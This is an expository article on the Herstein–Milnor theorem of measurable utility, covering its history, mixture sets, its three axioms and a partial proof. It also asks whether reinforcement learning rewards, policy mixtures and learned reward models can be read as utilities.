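# The Herstein–Milnor theory of measurable utility and whether rewards can be read as utilities

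## What economists meant by measurable utility, and what a reward is

The Herstein–Milnor theorem belongs to utility theory, the part of economics and mathematics that represents preferences by numbers. The mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor proved it in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility*, published in *Econometrica* in April 1953. It applies when alternatives can be combined by chance, so that a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of another is also an alternative. If a person's ranking of these alternatives meets three conditions, each alternative can be given a number so that better alternatives get higher numbers and a combination gets the average of its parts' numbers, weighted by their chances. Only the zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely. Economists of the time called such a number a measurable utility.

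Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. A reward is sometimes a utility, and it is natural to equate the two because economists and reinforcement learning researchers both average their numbers over chance outcomes. Telling when a reward is a utility requires knowing what economists meant by utility and how they obtained it.

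### Order and measurement

A preference relation ranks alternatives. The usual notation is x ≽ y when x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y when x is strictly better, and x ~ y when the two are equally good. A utility function represents the ranking if it gives x at least as high a number as y exactly when x ≽ y.

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 50, 2 and 1. The gaps are equal in the first list, while in the second the gap between tea and coffee is far larger than the gap between coffee and water. This difference doesn't represent anything about the person, because all we know is the order of their preferences. Numbers used this way are called ordinal, because any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

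Temperature scales show the relative sizes of temperature differences as well as the order of temperatures. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and on both scales the second gap is twice the first (20 against 10, 36 against 18). The ratios of the readings themselves change, since 40 is twice 20 but 104 is only about 1.5 times 68. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a positive affine transformation, which replaces a number u by au + b with a greater than zero. It preserves ratios of differences because b cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, and a cancels when one difference is divided by another. Numbers are cardinal, in the sense used here, when they are determined up to a positive affine transformation and no further.

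### Lotteries and expected utility

Ranking alternatives was enough for much of economics, but not for choices with uncertain outcomes. A lottery here is an alternative that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens, who published the first treatise on games of chance in 1657, valued lotteries over money by their average payoff. For example, if one hand hides three shillings and the other seven, he valued the chance to pick a hand at five shillings.

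That rule soon ran into a problem, as Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023). In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer described a game that pays one coin if tails first comes up on the first toss, two coins if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds half a coin to the average payoff (1 × 1/2, 2 × 1/4, 4 × 1/8), and there are infinitely many, so the average is infinite. Yet no sensible person would pay an unlimited sum to play. Cramer proposed instead averaging the money's value to the player, which he assumed grows more slowly than the sum itself. If that value is the square root of the sum, the game is worth just under three coins.

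Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli published a theory of the same type, now called expected utility theory. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …. In Moscati's example, a person can buy a five-euro ticket, one of 10,000, in a draw for a holiday in Greece. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing five euros has a utility of −7, the ticket's expected utility is 60,000 × 0.0001 − 7 × 0.9999, or about −1. If not buying has a utility of 0, the person does better not to buy.

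If the holiday's number is raised to 80,000, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the ticket's expected utility rises to about +1 and the advice reverses. An affine change never reverses the advice. If all the original numbers are doubled and increased by 3, the ticket's expected utility is about 1 and the utility of staying out is 3, so the person still keeps the five euros. Calculating expected utility therefore requires a cardinal utility, and an ordinal one is not enough.

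This was awkward because economists were giving up cardinal utility in the 1920s and 1930s. Choices between sure things seemed to reveal only an order of preference, and the "ordinalists" argued that economists should not assume more. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* point out that one cannot ask a rational agent to maximize the average of a quantity that does not exist. According to Moscati, few economists still supported expected utility by the early 1940s.

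### From 1944 to 1953

The solution was to look at choices between lotteries. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had seen in 1926 that such choices reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They added the proof in an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

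Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and finds B for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If expected utility represents this person's preferences, then u(B) = 0.7u(A) + 0.3u(C). This one indifference fixes a ratio of utility differences, since u(B) must lie 70% of the way from u(C) to u(A). Bernoulli had derived choices from utilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern reversed this by deriving utilities from preferences that satisfy certain conditions.

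Their list of conditions puzzled readers because it seemed to lack the independence condition. The version that matters for this history applies when a person finds two lotteries P and P′ equally good. If each is mixed with the same third lottery Q at the same odds, the person must find the two mixtures equally good as well. Anyone who maximizes expected utility must satisfy this condition, since swapping P for P′ doesn't change the mixture's expected utility. Neither the 1944 book nor its third edition of 1953 states the condition. Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) draws partly on letters and conversations with the people involved to reconstruct how the gap was discovered.

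Several people noticed the condition in the late 1940s. The economist Kenneth Arrow remembered learning of it in the corridors of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. It first appeared in print in 1950, in two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica*, one by the economist Jacob Marschak and the other by John Nash, on bargaining. Neither presented it as a discovery. Marschak, in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), made it the fourth of four postulates and showed that together they imply that a rational person maximizes the mathematical expectation of some quantity. "In this sense", Marschak wrote, utility is "measurable". This claim is narrower than the word suggests, because it concerns how the numbers combine under chance and leaves open whether they also measure how strongly a person wants something.

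How had von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a correct theorem without the condition? The French economist Edmond Malinvaud gave the published answer in 1952. What the 1944 book calls "utilities" are, at the outset, not numbers. They correspond to indifference classes, each of which collects all the lotteries that a person finds equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the operation of mixing to these classes. But mixing the class of P with the class of Q gives a definite class only if it makes no difference which member of each class one picks, and that is just what independence asserts. The assumption was in the notation all along. (Norman Dalkey, at RAND, had explained this in 1949, and hardly anyone noticed.)

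Von Neumann and Morgenstern had defended the step by comparing utility with mass. By weighing objects, people established that two objects placed together on a scale weigh the sum of their masses, and that replacing either one with another of equal mass does not move the needle. Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding claim about lotteries has no such empirical basis, and that later research on risky choice has found evidence against it as a description of behaviour.

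Another argument for independence is that the branches of a lottery exclude each other. Nobody gets both P and Q, so neither can add to the value of the other the way a right shoe adds to the value of a left one. This argument helped persuade Paul Samuelson of MIT, whom Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, describes as a severe critic at first. It did not persuade everyone. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented examples of choices that many people make and that violate independence.

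Herstein and Milnor wrote after the list of assumptions had been made explicit. According to the abstract, they aimed to get the same result while assuming less. Earlier treatments had built into the axioms a topology of the alternatives, which specifies which alternatives are close to each other. This made it possible to require that a slight change in an alternative never makes a person's preferences jump. Closeness is easy to define for sums of money or baskets of groceries, but much less clear for careers or surgical operations. Herstein and Milnor needed closeness to be defined only for the mixing weights, which are ordinary numbers between 0 and 1. They also allowed infinitely many sure outcomes, which is necessary if every possible sum of money is to count as an outcome. Finally, they weakened the axioms themselves by assuming independence only for half-and-half mixtures. Fishburn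 and Wakker call the result an efficient axiomatization.

Herstein and Milnor also generalized the alternatives, which can be any objects whose mixing follows a few rules. They need not be lotteries or have a built-in geometry. This generality makes the theorem easy to apply to a field that did not exist in 1953.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that learns) interacts with an environment (whatever it acts upon) in a series of steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The sequence of observations and actions so far is called the history, or trajectory. A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each possible action, for every history and new observation. The environment determines the probability of each possible next observation. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues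 (2022) multiply the policy's and the environment's probabilities together, step by step, to get the probability of every history of a given length. In economists' terms, choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery whose outcomes are histories.

A reward is a number attached to one step of a history. The return is the sum of the rewards along that history, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. For example, a cleaning robot might get −1 for each step it spends away from its charger and 10 for the step on which it arrives. If it arrives on the third step, the undiscounted return is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Arriving on the fifth step gives an undiscounted return of 6, so a policy that leads to either history with equal probability has an expected undiscounted return of 7. The learning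 algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Expected return is calculated like expected utility, with the return in place of the utility. But the reward is not the return, and we can't move its zero point as freely. If we add 2 to the robot's reward on every step, arriving on the third step brings a return of 1 + 1 + 12 = 14 and arriving on the fifth brings 16, so the robot does better to arrive later. Adding a constant to the utility of every history would not change which choice is best.

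Most of the standard theory also assumes that rewards are Markov, meaning they depend only on the latest step. A bonus for entering a room for the first time is not Markov unless the robot's observations include a record of the rooms it has visited.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. He claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of, without loss, as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's unstated assumptions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that whether it is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. For a way to make this exact, it refers to Bowling and colleagues, who treat a goal as a preference relation over histories, or over lotteries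 whose outcomes are histories. Under that definition, the hypothesis is the same type of claim as Herstein and Milnor's theorem, and one can ask which axioms it needs.

It also matters whose preferences they are. Bowling and colleagues separate the case in which the agent holds the goal from the case in which a designer holds it and wants the agent to pursue it. The second case is more common in practice. An engineer who writes a reward by hand has some behaviour in mind and makes up numbers, hoping that maximizing them will produce it. The numbers are not derived from a preference ranking, and the engineer may not have a complete one.

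Because good rewards are hard to write, engineers often learn them from people's choices. To train a language model, they typically have people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, a function that scores each response, so that the chosen responses tend to score higher, and train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. This is closer to what von Neumann and Morgenstern did, because it derives numbers from preferences. But people compare two definite responses. Engineers don't ask them whether they would take a middling response for certain over a 70% chance of an excellent one, which is the kind of question that gave the economists their cardinal scale. The reward model's scale usually comes from an assumption about how the gap between two scores determines how often people choose the higher-scoring response.

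Reading a reward as a utility in the 1953 sense therefore raises three questions. First, do the preferences behind the reward satisfy the axioms, so that a utility over whole histories exists? Second, if it exists, does it split into rewards for single steps, given that the theorem does not involve time? Third, do the choices people have actually made determine its values, or would many different utilities fit those choices equally well?

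## The set of alternatives and the operation of mixing them

Herstein and Milnor's axioms concern a person's ranking of mixtures, so they first had to define mixing. They did this without mentioning probability. In a mixture set, any two members x and y and any weight λ from 0 to 1 determine another member, xλy. One can read xλy as "λ parts x and 1 − λ parts y", or as a gamble that gives x with probability λ and y otherwise. The operation must obey three rules:

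- **Full weight:** x1y = x. A mixture that is all x is just x.
- **Swapping:** xλy = y(1 − λ)x. Thirty percent x with 70% y is the same as 70% y with 30% x.
- **Dilution:** (xλy)μy = x(λμ)y. If a jug holds half syrup and half water, and a glass is half from the jug and half water, then the glass is a quarter syrup.

Pázman's *Mixture Sets and Convex Sets* (1972) gives short proofs of two consequences of these rules. One is that mixing x with itself at any weight λ gives x. Swapping turns x0x into x1x, which is x by the full-weight rule. By dilution, (x0x)λx = x(0 × λ)x = x0x. Replacing x0x with x on both sides gives xλx = x.

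The other consequence concerns two mixtures of the same pair:

(xαy)μ(xβy) = x(μα + (1 − μ)β)y

For example, equal parts of a 20% mixture and a 60% mixture make a 40% mixture. To prove the general rule, suppose that α is no larger than β (if it is larger, swap the two mixtures) and that β is above zero (if it is zero, both mixtures are y). Call the richer mixture z, so z = xβy. The weaker mixture is z diluted with y, because z(α/β)y = xαy. The rest is swapping and diluting:

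1. Swapping rewrites the weaker mixture as y(1 − α/β)z.
2. Mixing this with z at weight μ gives y(μ − μα/β)z, by dilution.
3. Swapping back gives z(1 − μ + μα/β)y.
4. Replacing z with xβy and diluting once more gives x(μα + (1 − μ)β)y.

Mixing two mixtures of the same pair therefore gives another mixture of that pair, with weights found by averaging theirs in the proportions of the mix. But no rule involves three different elements, so the rules allow some odd mixture sets.

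### Lotteries, convex sets and stranger cases

Lotteries satisfy the rules. If P gives some prize with probability p and Q gives it with probability q, their mixture PλQ gives it with probability λp + (1 − λ)q. The full-weight and swapping rules follow immediately from this formula. For dilution, mixing PλQ with Q at weight μ gives the prize with probability μ(λp + (1 − λ)q) + (1 − μ)q, which simplifies to λμp + (1 − λμ)q.

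Convex sets also satisfy the rules. A set of points is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. The mixture xλy is the point λx + (1 − λ)y on that segment. Lotteries over three outcomes form a convex set, which one can draw as a triangle with the three sure outcomes at its corners.

Herstein and Milnor remarked that every convex set is a mixture set, but did not address the converse. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, showed that the converse is false. One counterexample has three members and works like rock, paper, scissors. Whenever both weights are above zero, a mixture of x and y is y, a mixture of y and z is z, and a mixture of z and x is x. Dilution holds, since (xλy)μy is yμy, which is y, and x(λμ)y is also y. But the result of mixing all three depends on the order. Mixing x½y and z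 in equal parts gives y½z, which is z. Mixing y and z in the ratio one to two, then combining three quarters of the result with one quarter x, should give the same blend, but the first step gives z and the second gives x.

Mongin shows that the dilution rule excludes a less extreme version, in which xλy is x when λ is above some positive threshold and y otherwise. If xλy is x for some weight λ below 1, diluting it again with y at the same weight still gives x, and so does every further dilution. But repeated dilution eventually brings the share of x below the threshold, where the mixture should be y.

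Pázman gives a less artificial case, an eighth of the surface of a sphere, with mixtures taken along the shortest arc between two points. Let x be the point on the equator at longitude 0°, y the point on the equator at 90° east, and z the North Pole. Going halfway from x to y and then halfway to z leads to a point at 45° north, 45° east. Mixing y and z first, in the ratio one to two, gives a point at 60° north, and going a quarter of the way from there to x leads to about 53° north, 50° east. Both routes use a quarter x, a quarter y and half z, but they end at different points, whereas on a flat surface they would end at the same one.

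Two further conditions restore convexity. One is associativity, which says that the order of mixing three things doesn't matter if their final shares are the same:

(xλy)μz = x(λμ)(yνz), where ν = μ(1 − λ)/(1 − λμ) and λμ is less than 1

The other condition is cancellation: if xλy = xλz for some λ strictly between 0 and 1, then y = z. Mongin proves that a mixture set satisfies both conditions exactly when its members can be matched one to one with the points of a convex set in a way that preserves mixtures.

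Neither condition implies the other. The piece of sphere satisfies cancellation, because the first part of an arc and its share of the total length determine where the arc ends, but it fails associativity. For the opposite case, Pázman takes the numbers from 0 to 1 and adds a twin of 0, a separate member that mixes with everything else exactly as 0 does. This set satisfies associativity but not cancellation, because mixing 1 equally with 0 gives the same result as mixing 1 equally with the twin.

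Mongin later found that the mathematician Marshall Stone had proved essentially this result in 1949, and Melvin Hausner a version of it in 1954. Capraro and Fritz (2011) adapt Stone's proof in *On the Axiomatization of Convex Subsets of Banach Spaces*. They start with a space that has a separate axis for every alternative, then collapse it so that the point for xλy coincides with the weighted average of the points for x and y. Cancellation ensures that two different alternatives don't end up on the same point. Mathematicians still study mixing as an operation in its own right. *Semitopological Barycentric Algebras* (2025) traces the subject to Stone and to independent work by Hellmuth Kneser in 1952. One reason it gives for studying mixing is that probability distributions, such as lotteries, can be mixed, but the usual vector operations are not available for them because doubling a distribution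 doesn't give another distribution.

In the rock, paper, scissors set, a linear utility must give x½y the average of the values of x and y. Since x½y is y, x and y must have equal values, and the same argument applies to the other pairs. Anyone who strictly prefers one member to another violates the continuity axiom, because the mixture stays y until the share of x reaches 100%, then jumps to x. The theorem remains true of this set, but it covers only people who don't care which member they get.

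### Compound lotteries

A compound lottery has other lotteries among its prizes. Under the usual assumption, called the reduction principle, a person treats a compound lottery as the same thing as the simple lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities. The formula above for mixing lotteries includes this assumption because it records only the final probability of each prize.

Mongin found that the Herstein–Milnor theorem needs only part of this principle. Suppose every lottery has exactly two branches, each leading to a prize or to another such lottery. One such lottery gives a 1/4 chance of $1 and a 3/4 chance of a second lottery, which pays $1 with probability 1/3 and $2 with probability 2/3. The total chance of $1 is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Because $1 is a prize at both stages, the dilution rule applies, and the whole lottery is the same alternative as an even chance of $1 or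 $2.

If the first prize is changed to $3, the lottery offers a 1/4 chance of $3 and a 3/4 chance of the second lottery, which pays $1 with probability 1/3 and $2 with probability 2/3. Another lottery offers a 1/4 chance of $1 and a 3/4 chance of a lottery that pays $3 with probability 1/3 and $2 with probability 2/3. Both end in $1 with probability 1/4, $2 with probability 1/2 and $3 with probability 1/4. Under the mixture-set rules they remain two separate alternatives, and this framework doesn't include the simple three-prize lottery, but Herstein and Milnor's theorem still applies.

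Mongin sees "no significant gain of content" in this. It is odd to accept the reduction of some many-stage lotteries while having no way to describe a single draw with three prizes. Mongin recommends adding associativity and cancellation, or simply starting from a convex set. The gain also seems small because the axioms on preferences require indifference between the two lotteries ending in $1, $2 or $3, even though the weaker rules don't require them to be the same lottery. A linear utility gives both the value ¼u($1) + ½u($2) + ¼u($3).

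The rules do exclude some cases, which is easier to see outside decision theory. Mongin repeats a report that blending two different gasolines, each with an octane number of 100, can give a gasoline with an octane number of 105. If "gasoline of octane 100" counts as a single alternative, then mixing it with itself has produced a different alternative, and the law xλx = x fails. Describing the gasolines in more detail fixes this, because the two then count as different alternatives.

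### When some pairs cannot be mixed

A mixture set must contain every mixture of every pair. *Axioms for measuring utility on partial mixture sets* (O'Callaghan, 2018) drops this requirement. In a partial mixture set, the three rules hold wherever a mixture exists, but some pairs have no mixtures. An earlier version, *Axioms for measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges* (O'Callaghan, 2017), borrows an example from von Neumann and Morgenstern in which people often choose how much milk to have in their tea, but nobody offers them blends of tea and coffee.

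If some mixtures are missing, Herstein and Milnor's axioms don't guarantee a linear utility. Suppose someone likes tea and coffee equally, and likes lemon juice and cream equally but less than tea or coffee. The only blends available are tea with lemon and coffee with cream. A linear utility must give half tea, half lemon the same value as half coffee, half cream, because both lie halfway between the same two numbers. But Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom only compares mixtures that share an ingredient, and these two don't. If coffee with lemon were available, it would share an ingredient with each blend, and the axioms would make the person indifferent between all three. Without it, the person can prefer either blend to the other without breaking any axiom.

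O'Callaghan therefore assumes the missing comparison directly: if each ingredient of one half-and-half mixture is exactly as good as its counterpart in another, the two mixtures are equally good. Two more assumptions ensure that chains of available mixtures connect any alternative to any better one, and that these chains fix a single scale. A linear utility then exists and is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

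When two alternatives have no mixture, a lottery can often provide one. For example, anyone with a coin can offer an even chance of tea or coffee. Partial mixture sets are more useful when the people or programs involved have no shared source of randomness. O'Callaghan's example is a game in which each player randomizes separately. Two plans for the whole group then have a mixture only if they differ in what a single player does, because otherwise the players would have to coordinate their random choices.

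### Mixing policies

In reinforcement learning the lotteries are probability distributions over histories, and like other lotteries they form a mixture set. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) ranks them by expected return. Engineers choose these distributions indirectly, by choosing policies, and Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward gets its meaning from the preferences over policies that it stands for. Applying the theory to those preferences requires a definition of a mixture of two policies.

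Researchers use the term "mixture policy" for two different things, which *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) calls episodic mixtures and step mixtures. In an episodic mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of an episode (one complete run of the task) and follows it to the end. In a step mixture, it picks again after every step or every few steps.

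Suppose a robot has to get round a pillar in two sideways steps. Two steps left (LL) or two steps right (RR) take it clear, and one step each way leaves it where it started. LL and RR are worth 1 and the other histories are worth 0. The policies "always L" and "always R" are both worth 1. A fair coin can mix them in either way:

| History | Worth | Chance with one flip at the start | Chance with a flip at every step |
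|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| LR | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| RL | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| RR | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Expected worth | | 1 | ½ |

Flipping once at the start gives the mixture a value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the average of its parts, as a linear utility requires. Flipping at every step halves that value, because the second flip creates histories that neither policy would produce.

Flipping a coin at every step obeys the three mixture-set rules. If the robot steps left with probability p each time, mixing that policy with "always R", with weight μ on the original policy, makes the probability μp. But the expected worth of the mixture is not generally the weighted average of the two policies' expected worths. The policy's expected worth is p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 to ½ as p goes from 0 to ½ and then rises again. This also violates independence. "Always L" and "always R" are equally good, but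 mixing "always L" with itself leaves the value at 1, while mixing "always R" with "always L" in equal parts lowers it to ½. When the theorem is about utilities of whole histories, mixing therefore means a single flip at the start, which averages the probabilities of those histories.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) uses episodic mixtures to keep expected return above a threshold while the agent learns. The mixture's average return can meet the threshold even when one of its policies falls below it, and the agent may follow that policy for an entire episode. A linear utility does not reflect this shortfall, because it depends only on the average.

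*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) describes how an agent can also reproduce the single flip while choosing its actions one at a time, if it remembers what it did. The agent starts with a weighted collection of complete plans and chooses each action with probability equal to the total weight of the plans that specify it. It then discards the plans that specified a different action and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the pillar example, it steps left with probability ½. If it does, it discards "always R" and must step left again. The histories are LL and RR with probability ½ each, as before.

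A robot that chooses its second step without knowing its first can't do this, because it can rule out both LR and RL only by fixing both steps in advance. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) makes the general point that a mixture drawn at the start need not match any single policy that looks only at the current state, because the agent's earlier actions carry information about its later ones.

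Whether the available policies form a mixture set of the right kind depends on memory. Bowling and colleagues let policies depend on the whole history, which makes every mixture drawn at the start available. Forgetful policies randomize separately at each time step, just as O'Callaghan's players randomize separately from one another. "Left, then left" and "left, then right" have a proper mixture because they differ at only one step, and a coin flip at that step has the same effect as one at the start. "Left, then left" and "right, then right" have no proper mixture because they differ at both steps, and a forgetful policy can't coordinate the two flips.

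### Who flips the coin

When we treat distributions over histories as the alternatives, we assume that the source of the randomness does not matter. Many reinforcement learning algorithms violate this assumption by adding an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions unpredictably. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that the bonus makes a random choice between actions worth more than the weighted average of their values, which contradicts the independence axiom.

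The effect is large enough to reverse the ranking in the pillar example. Suppose the bonus equals the entropy, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for an even choice between two actions. If something outside the robot picks "always L" or "always R" at the start, the robot makes no random choices and the value is 1. If the robot flips the coin itself on the first step and then repeats that step, the value is about 1.69, although every history has the same probability as before. If it flips at both steps, the value is ½ + 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.89, which is the highest of the three even though the robot gets past the pillar only half the time.

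Pitis reconciles the bonus with expected utility by applying independence only to lotteries over fixed plans, "selected by nature prior to execution", and using separate axioms for the agent's own choices. On this account, the bonus is the value of being able to choose, since an agent that controls its own randomness can still change course if it learns something new. This argument is weak in the pillar example, where there is nothing to learn. The account also changes the alternatives. As with the two gasolines, they must be described more finely, here by who made each random choice as well as by which histories are likely. A utility defined on histories alone cannot represent preferences that depend on who made the choice.

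## The three axioms on preferences

The rules for mixing settle what the alternatives are. Herstein and Milnor then placed three conditions on a person's ranking of them. In the notation used so far, and following the restatement by Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, the conditions are:

- **Weak order:** ≽ is complete (for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z).
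- **Mixture continuity:** for any x, y and z, the sets {λ : xλy ≽ z} and {λ : z ≽ xλy} are closed.
- **Independence:** if x ~ z, then x½y ~ z½y for any y.

### Weak order

The first axiom requires that a person can rank every pair of options and that these rankings are transitive. For example, if someone likes a flat by the park at least as much as one by the station, and the one by the station at least as much as one above a bakery, they must like the park flat at least as much as the bakery flat.

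Few people object to transitivity as a standard for sensible choice, but unless a person is indifferent between very different sums of money, it requires their ranking to reflect differences too small for them to notice. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, imagines a person who is indifferent between any two sums that are close enough together. Suppose sums one cent apart are close enough. Then $0 ties with $0.01, which ties with $0.02, and after 100 billion such steps transitivity makes the person indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

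Completeness has had more critics. A student torn between medicine and music may prefer neither career to the other, yet not find them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that assuming completeness was an appropriate idealization. The game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 published the first systematic theory without it, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for rational people.

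### Mixture continuity

A set of weights is closed if it contains every weight that its members approach. The weights from 0 to 1, inclusive, form a closed set. If 1 is removed, the set is no longer closed, because its members still approach 1.

Suppose a shop across town charges €20 less than the one next door, and driving there carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Let x be saving €20, y be dying and z be shopping next door, so that x ≻ z ≻ y. The drive is the mixture xλy, where λ is the chance of arriving safely. If the driver refuses to accept any risk of death for €20, then z is better than xλy whenever λ < 1, but worse when λ = 1. The set {λ : z ≽ xλy} is therefore not closed, and the driver violates the axiom. The other set, {λ : xλy ≽ z}, contains only 1 and is closed, so the axiom has to require both sets to be closed to rule out these preferences.

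A driver who obeys the axiom accepts some risk, but the axiom puts no lower limit on it, so the risk may be one in a trillion.

Aumann stated the condition without mentioning sets. If every mixture of x and y that contains some x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. As the share of x falls to zero, a strict preference can become a tie, but it can't reverse. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, explain that Aumann's condition is equivalent to Herstein and Milnor's for any preferences that satisfy independence at every weight.

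### Independence

Suppose a traveller finds a train trip and a boat trip equally good. Independence requires that an even chance of the train trip or staying home be exactly as good as an even chance of the boat trip or staying home. The two gambles differ only in which trip the traveller might take, and the traveller finds those trips equally good.

This reasoning depends on the mixing being done by chance. McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people's preferences satisfy independence when the alternatives are drinks with different proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. These drinks form a mixture set, but each ingredient affects how the others taste. A person can like a spoonful of sugar and a spoonful of milk equally and still care which one goes into the coffee.

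The usual textbook axioms differ from Herstein and Milnor's in two of the three places:

| | Herstein and Milnor | Usual textbook version |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Complete and transitive | The same |
| Continuity | {λ : xλy ≽ z} and {λ : z ≽ xλy} are closed | If x ≻ y ≻ z, then xλz ≻ y ≻ xδz for some λ and δ strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | If x ~ z, then x½y ~ z½y | x ≽ z exactly when xλy ≽ zλy, for every λ above 0 and below 1 |

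The textbook continuity condition is called the Archimedean condition. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) treats the textbook independence condition as a kind of invariance, because mixing each of two alternatives with the same third one must leave their ranking unchanged.

Herstein and Milnor's version covers only ties and equal mixtures, so on its own it can be very weak. Suppose a person ranks lotteries for a prize by the chance of winning, except that they put a certain win last. They satisfy the axiom trivially because no two different chances tie. But they violate the textbook version. They prefer no chance of winning to a certain win, yet when each is mixed equally with a 50% chance, the results are 25% and 75%, and they prefer 75%.

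Mixture continuity rules out this person's preferences. It requires the set of chances of winning that they find at least as good as 50% to be closed, but that set runs from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. Herstein and Milnor could assume only a weak form of independence because, together with continuity, it implies the full form.

### From equal mixtures to every weight

Denti calls the theorem "much harder" to prove from the weak axiom and proves it from the textbook version instead. Starting from the weak axiom also requires showing that it, together with the other two axioms, implies the textbook version.

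If x ~ z, then independence gives x½y ~ z½y. Independence also applies to these two mixtures, so mixing each equally with y gives (x½y)½y ~ (z½y)½y. By the dilution rule, this is x¼y ~ z¼y.

Reaching ¾ takes two replacements, because each use of the axiom changes only one ingredient:

1. The mixture x¾y consists of equal parts x and x½y.
2. Since x ~ z, it ties with equal parts z and x½y.
3. Since x½y ~ z½y, that in turn ties with equal parts z and z½y.
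4. Equal parts z and z½y make z¾y, so x¾y ~ z¾y by transitivity.

The same two replacements work for the midpoint of any two weights already covered. From ¼ and ½ we get ⅜, from ½ and ¾ we get ⅝, and by continuing we reach every weight of the form k/2ⁿ.

The result remains to be proved for weights such as ⅓. The sequence ¼, 5/16, 21/64, … approaches ⅓, and xλy and zλy are equally good when λ is any of these weights. Mixture continuity does not directly imply that they are equally good at ⅓, because it applies to comparisons between a changing mixture and a fixed alternative, and both xλy and zλy change with λ. The proof therefore has to place a fixed alternative between them.

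We first show that if p ≻ q, every mixture of the two with a weight on p strictly between 0 and 1 is worse than p and better than q. Suppose instead that some such mixture were at least as good as p. Lowering the weight on p from there to 0 turns the mixture into q, which is worse than p, so by continuity some mixture along the way is exactly as good as p.

The set of weights λ at which pλq ~ p is closed, since p is fixed. It also contains the midpoint of any two of its members, because we can replace both mixtures by p, and p mixed with itself is p. A closed set with that property has no gaps, so it runs from some smallest weight t up to 1. Here t is above 0 because q doesn't tie with p.

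Suppose t is 0.6. Then p ~ p(0.6)q, and mixing each equally with p(0.4)q gives p(0.7)q and p(0.5)q, which must also tie. The first ties with p because 0.7 lies between 0.6 and 1, so the second does too. But 0.5 is smaller than 0.6, which was supposed to be the smallest such weight. For any other t, the same contradiction follows if we replace 0.4 with a weight s that is below t but close enough to it that the midpoint of s and 1 is at least t. So no mixture is as good as p, and the same argument with better and worse exchanged shows that every mixture is better than q.

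If x ~ z, then x⅓y ~ z⅓y as well. Suppose instead that x⅓y ≻ z⅓y, and let w be the equal mixture of the two. Then x⅓y ≻ w ≻ z⅓y. The weights λ at which w ≽ xλy form a closed set that does not contain ⅓, so xλy ≻ w throughout some interval around ⅓. Similarly, w ≻ zλy throughout some interval around ⅓. The overlap of these intervals contains a weight of the form k/2ⁿ, at which xλy ≻ w ≻ zλy. This contradicts the earlier result that xλy ~ zλy at all such weights. The same argument applies if z⅓y ≻ x⅓y, and at any weight other than ⅓.

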